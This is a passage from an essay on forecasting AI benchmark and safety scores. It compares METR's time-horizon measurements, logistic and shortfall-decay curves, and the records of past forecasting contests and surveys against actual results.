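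METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. One gave every model the same slope, and another capped the chance of success at 99.5%. Some used curves with thicker tails, and others used running averages or flexible curves with no fixed formula. As mentioned earlier, these fits changed the 50% horizon by up to 35% and the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The common slope gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit, which suggests that there are too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

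The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few optimisation problems on which the model did unusually well.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

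METR's published interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI noted this range and quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Adding harder tasks helps for a while. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase in the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But by May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

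A further update in November added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the new tasks require judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. Models designed some evaluations, for example, but METR staff considered none of them useful. Adding longer tasks can therefore change what a test measures, and a series that includes scores from both versions may change slope for that reason alone.

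The UK AI Security Institute has reached the same limit with its hacking tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the Institute caps the amount of text models can process in each attempt. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that the Institute cannot calculate a time horizon. Its longest task takes people 12 hours.

The growth rate is more stable than the individual readings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four to seven months, that factor moves a crossing date by about five to eight months. This is an advantage over a percentage near its ceiling,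 where a small error can move the date by years. The advantage holds only if the error is about the same for every model. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

### Which vertical axis?

The leading models improve along a roughly straight line on Ho and colleagues' scale and exponentially on METR's. These trends largely agree, because under the conversion formula a constant gain in ability multiplies the horizon by a constant factor.

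The argument for using time is that people understand hours, and an hour is the same length everywhere on the scale. But if the horizon measured ability directly, Opus 4.6 would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined, because METR's figure rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can delegate, since a failure on a longer task can take longer to fix.

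Ability scores avoid that conclusion, but the distances between them depend on the assumed logistic curve. This matters when the scores are used to measure acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, based partly on faster gains at Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if a unit at the top of the index represents the same improvement as a unit lower down. A change in the mix of tests could also make progress appear faster, for example if the newer tests concentrate on skills that developers have recently improved.

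A forecaster who only wants a date needs an axis on which the trend is regular and the target has a clear position, but doesn't have to decide which axis measures "true" ability. It is still hard to tell from a few points whether a trend is regular, and Moss's four trajectories for METR's data show that removing the ceiling doesn't determine the shape of the curve.

### Restating the target

A target of 99% has no automatic equivalent in hours or units of ability. In the earlier example with two linked tests, 99% on the old test corresponds to an ability of 4.6. A model with that ability would score 66% on the new test, where a forecaster could measure the model's ability much more precisely.

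But the conversion assumed that one unit of ability adds one logit on both tests. If it adds two logits on the new test, the equivalent target there is 91%. We can't tell which assumption is right from Model B alone, because a single pair of scores can't determine both the new test's difficulty and its slope. At least one more model has to take both tests, preferably one that scores well below 100% on the old test. Without that, switching to the new scale removes the uncertainty about the ceiling but makes the target uncertain.

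Effort is easier to interpret for some purposes. A developer that wants to deter attackers who would give up after 100 hours can set a target of 100 expert hours instead of a percentage. It would have to specify the attackers' skill and tools, because better tools can shorten an attack even if the model hasn't changed. It would also need several independent attempts on each model. If testers stop without finding an attack, the forecaster should record the result as "more than" the time spent, because treating the testers' time limit as the answer would make the scale bounded again.

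Converting a single percentage to an unbounded scale, such as logits or expected attempts, adds no information if there is no harder test to link it to, because the forecast still rests on the same few failures. The switch is worthwhile when several models have taken both an old test and a harder one, or when testers can keep working until they find failures.

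## How have such forecasts turned out?

Very few published forecasts of safety scores have come due, so most of the evidence comes from capability tests. One forecasting contest covered both.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The tests were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Something Something v2 (video classification) and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (the share of pictures a classifier still gets right when they have been altered to fool it). Between 60 and 70 people took part, and each test had $5,000 in prizes.

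| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the ranges could be, which may partly explain the misses. But Steinhardt also hired Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which faced no such limit. The 2022 MATH result was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

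The contest's MATH forecasts were close to a logit-linear curve. They rose from the 2021 record of 6.9% to 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for 2022 to 2025, or about 0.7 logits a year. The actual record reached 50.3% in one jump, when Google published results for its Minerva model on the day the 2022 forecasts came due. If the paper had appeared a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a record jumps like this, a forecast for a single date can look good or bad by chance.

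The CIFAR-10 record from March 2021 still stood in June 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. The first model to pass the 70.4% predicted for that date appeared in February 2023, about eight months late. In June 2025, the contest's last date, the official record was still the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues had set the year before, only 3.3 points above the forecast for June 2022.

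Curve fitting would have done no better. The next table shows three curves fitted to the four records from May 2019 to March 2021, using the leaderboard's current scores.

| 30 June | Straight line | Logit-linear | Shortfall decay | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71.8% | 71.3% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 76.0% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 80.2% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 84.4% | 81.1% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

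All three curves were too high every year, and for 2022 they were slightly less accurate than the contest's forecast. By 2025, the shortfall-decay curve was 5.7 points too high and the straight line was 10.7 points too high. The logit-linear curve reached 73.7% in early 2023, more than a year before any model did.

Scores fell short of the forecasts on only one test, which was also the only test of robustness. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety slowly. The later CIFAR-10 scores fit that pattern, but they come from one test of image classifiers and are weak evidence about how fast language models will become safer.

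### Slowing the trend by judgement

A year into the contest, Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gave new forecasts for MATH and MMLU, made after a one-hour exercise with the research group. The group started from the past rate of progress on MATH, where the record had risen by 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would have taken it from 50.3% to 85.1%. But progress on other tests had often slowed after large early gains, so Steinhardt judged that MATH would improve about 60% as fast as before, for a forecast of 71%.

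MMLU scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and Steinhardt expected them to rise at 75% of that rate, or 10.8 points over the year. His starting point was 74.2%, the score one could have reached by using Minerva for the science and mathematics questions and another existing model for the rest.

| Test | Trend continued | Trend slowed by judgement | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
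| MATH | 85% | 71% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 89% | 85% | 86.4% |

Slowing the trend reduced the error from about 15 points to less than 2 on MATH, and from 2 or 3 points to less than 2 on MMLU. Steinhardt's group also listed possible improvements, such as better training data and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add. This gave about 79% for MMLU, and Steinhardt settled on 83%. The results were at the 41st percentile of the final MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of the final MMLU forecast, both well within the expected range.

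The list of improvements was mostly right. Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. Hypermind's forecasters did much worse on MMLU. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, below what existing models could achieve in combination.

Shortfall decay would have produced almost the same MATH forecast without any judgement. The score rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in 15 months, or 2.9 points a month, so the shortfall fell from 93.1 points to 49.7. If the shortfall kept shrinking at the same percentage rate for another year, the score would reach 70%. A logit-linear curve through the same two readings gives 89%, which is higher than the straight line gives. The result favours shortfall decay, but it is one forecast from two readings, and the second reading was a sudden jump.

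The result also depended on the rules. Soon after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Some readers thought this shouldn't count, because the human scores came from people working without calculators. A forecaster who hadn't specified the rules could have claimed that either 70% or 84% was about right.

### S-curves for agent benchmarks

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of using S-curves to forecast the best score on a test. Two fitted a logistic S-curve directly to scores, against either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The other four used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step, either Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or PC-1, a number that summarises results on many tests.

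The backtest covered 38 language models and six tests. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Method | From training computation | From release date |
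|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve fitted directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Someone forecasting a safety score would usually fit a curve directly to release dates. Here, that method had a typical error of 12.5 points, even though some of the forecasts looked only two months ahead. For a model at 90%, an error that large would exceed the 10 points left before 100%, though errors should be smaller near the ceiling because there is less room for them.

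Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo method to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They chose Elo, although PC-1 had done slightly better in the backtest, because almost all leading models had an Elo rating. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent program and for the best programs available, because scores differed greatly between them. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple program and 62.2% with the best public one.

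For January 2026, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple program and 87% with the best ones. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking competition tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%, respectively. They predicted a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, where human experts score 1, but they only had data from agents that METR had made little effort to optimise.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results, along with the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents for the same tests. Where there are two S-curve forecasts, the table shows the higher one.

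| Test | S-curve forecast | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the two percentage scores, the S-curves came slightly closer than the survey, but both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues noted that developers had put much less work into improving their agents' Cybench results, so some of the later gain may have come from better agent programs. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because the forecasts left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

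The RE-Bench comparison is less fair to the S-curve because the forecast assumed little optimisation. The result also covers only five of the seven tasks.

The paper also forecast dates, so it provides a rare test of a crossing date. It predicted that, with the best agent programs, the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. In February 2026 the record was still 80.9%, and it stayed about nine points short of the target until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The central date was only about a month early because of this single 13-point jump, which the smooth curve had not predicted.

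For RE-Bench, the fitted curve reached the human experts' score of 1 around December 2026, but a model passed that score about a year earlier. This was within the forecast's 95% range, but the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

With the simple agent program, the forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, almost two years later than with the best programs. Safety scores similarly depend on how hard testers try to make a model fail. If testers put in more effort each year, the scores would show less progress than if they always repeated the same attacks, and the forecast date would be later.

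### A slowdown that didn't arrive

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published a logistic curve fitted to METR's time horizons and estimated that growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future. A likely reason is that Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the horizons.

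Fitting raw horizons and fitting their logarithms give very different weight to old and new models. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 137. Suppose a curve is wrong by a factor of two for GPT-4, at 8 minutes, and by 10% for GPT-5. On the raw scale, the squared errors are 16 and 188, so the GPT-5 error counts about 12 times as much. On the logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error counts about 53 times as much. A fit to raw horizons therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and is barely affected by the several years of exponential growth before them.

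Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because METR had minimised a different kind of error. Their curve also has one more parameter than METR's, and they scored it on the data they fitted it to.

Since a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, the date implies a limit. In June 2025, the fitted curve was passing between o3, at about an hour and a half, and GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes. That puts its ceiling at roughly three to four and a half hours. METR's estimates for the models that came after the fitted data are mostly higher:

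| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is still above the implied ceiling. METR changed its test between the two sets of figures, which exaggerates the growth somewhat but doesn't account for it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems measured on both versions and finds that a doubling on the old version corresponds to multiplying by about 2.3 on the new one. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, a factor of about 2.5 on the new version, would then be a factor of about 2.1 on the old.

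The simple exponential also predicted growth that was too slow. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, in line with METR's long-run estimate, they would have reached only about 4 hours by February 2026. METR continued its chart until Claude Mythos in May. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how METR estimates the horizons but do not dispute the exponential growth.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by its reasoning ability. The inflection point fell in November 2024 for basic ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. With the same seven-month doubling, the exponential would have reached about 7 hours that July, a level Opus 4.6 had already passed in February.

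Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. The episode partly supports them, since changing how the fit measures error was apparently enough to move the inflection point from the distant future into the past. But the paper also argued that the data did not support exponential growth even over short periods, a claim that later models make hard to defend. *Position*, a later conference version, repeats the argument under a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

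The best-known criticism is Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of premature predictions of a slowdown. The others are United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, and official forecasts that repeatedly showed the growth of solar power stopping. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but sees no reason for it to end just when someone analyses it.

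Alexander thinks the best way to predict a slowdown is to understand what drives the trend. For anyone who doesn't, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the form he uses, the chance that a trend of age *T* lasts at least another *s* years is

*T*/(*T* + *s*)

If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, it is seven years old. The median remaining time is then seven years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

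Alexander chose his examples because the predictions went wrong, so they can't show how often people predict a slowdown correctly. Lindy's Law is also difficult to apply to a bounded metric, because it doesn't specify which trend should continue. A score of 90% can't keep rising by 5 points a year for seven years, but its distance from 100% could keep halving. The rule also implies that a fair number of trends will end early. The CIFAR-10 trend was almost five years old in April 2024, so the rule gave it a 29% chance of ending within two years, and its slowdown after that date was not especially surprising.

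### Which way do the errors run?

Three of the four contest forecasts of capability for 2022 were too low, as were four of the five survey forecasts for 2025, although two of those four were almost exactly right. The large misses in the survey were on Cybench and on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. The median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, and the eventual score was 72.6%. Epoch AI attributes the Cybench miss partly to respondents who didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and partly to others who expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

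Other collections of forecasts show the opposite. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews a sample of predictions about 2025 and finds that most overestimated progress. The likely reason it gives is that people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. The contest and the survey avoid this bias because they asked everyone the same questions, although their participants still chose to take part.

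An analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. A later analysis found that the website's forecasts on some AI questions were less accurate than its average. Neither finding supports a standard correction for every prediction.

The evidence on safety comes from one series. The CIFAR-10 contest forecast for 2022 was too high, and so were all the curves fitted to the records up to 2021 and up to 2024. These errors all reflect the same slow progress on one problem, so they are not independent. Still, they suggest that forecasters shouldn't move the predicted date for reaching a safety target earlier just because capability forecasts have tended to be too cautious.

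The two kinds of test may also differ because a harder attack lowers the robustness scores of existing models, as happened several times on CIFAR-10, whereas nobody makes a mathematics test harder for a model that has already taken it. Companies may also put more effort into capabilities than into resisting attacks on small images. If so, a safety score that matters to customers could improve much faster than the CIFAR-10 record did.

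### Does any curve have the best record?

Among the simple curves for bounded scores, shortfall decay has given the most accurate forecasts. It came closer than the straight line or the logit-linear curve on CIFAR-10, whether fitted to the records up to 2021 or up to 2024, and on MATH in 2023. But progress slowed in all of these cases, and shortfall decay predicts the slowest progress of the three curves, so its success doesn't show that developers were fixing a constant share of the remaining failures each year.

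Cybench is a counterexample. Its best score rose from 35% to 82% in about a year, and the logistic forecast was 16 points too low. A shortfall-decay curve slows from the start, so its forecast would probably have been even lower. On METR's unbounded scale, an exponential came closer than the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues, which levelled off too soon.

Larger comparisons do not settle which curve to use either. Ho and colleagues, in their work on linking benchmarks, also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of the logistic curve. The two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. Krakauer's mixed results come from the same data used for fitting, so they don't test forecasts.

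Costa compared six systems that had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gap between the two tests was roughly constant on the logit and probit scales, but not in percentage points or on a logarithmic scale. This is some evidence for using logits to convert scores between those two tests, but it doesn't show that the logits of successive models will rise in a straight line over time.

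Most of these forecasts also covered scores well below the ceiling. The CIFAR-10 record was below 74%, MATH was at 70%, and Cybench and MMLU were between 80% and 90%. SWE-bench Verified passed 90%, but in a jump that none of the smooth curves describes. These forecasts therefore provide almost no evidence on how well any curve predicts the rise from 95% to 99%, where the choice of curve matters most.

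Most of the forecasts looked only about a year ahead. Even the CIFAR-10 backtest covered only four years, although a target of 99% on that test could be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how short-range accuracy relates to medium-range accuracy as an open question. The institute hopes to answer it as its forecasts for 2030 come due.
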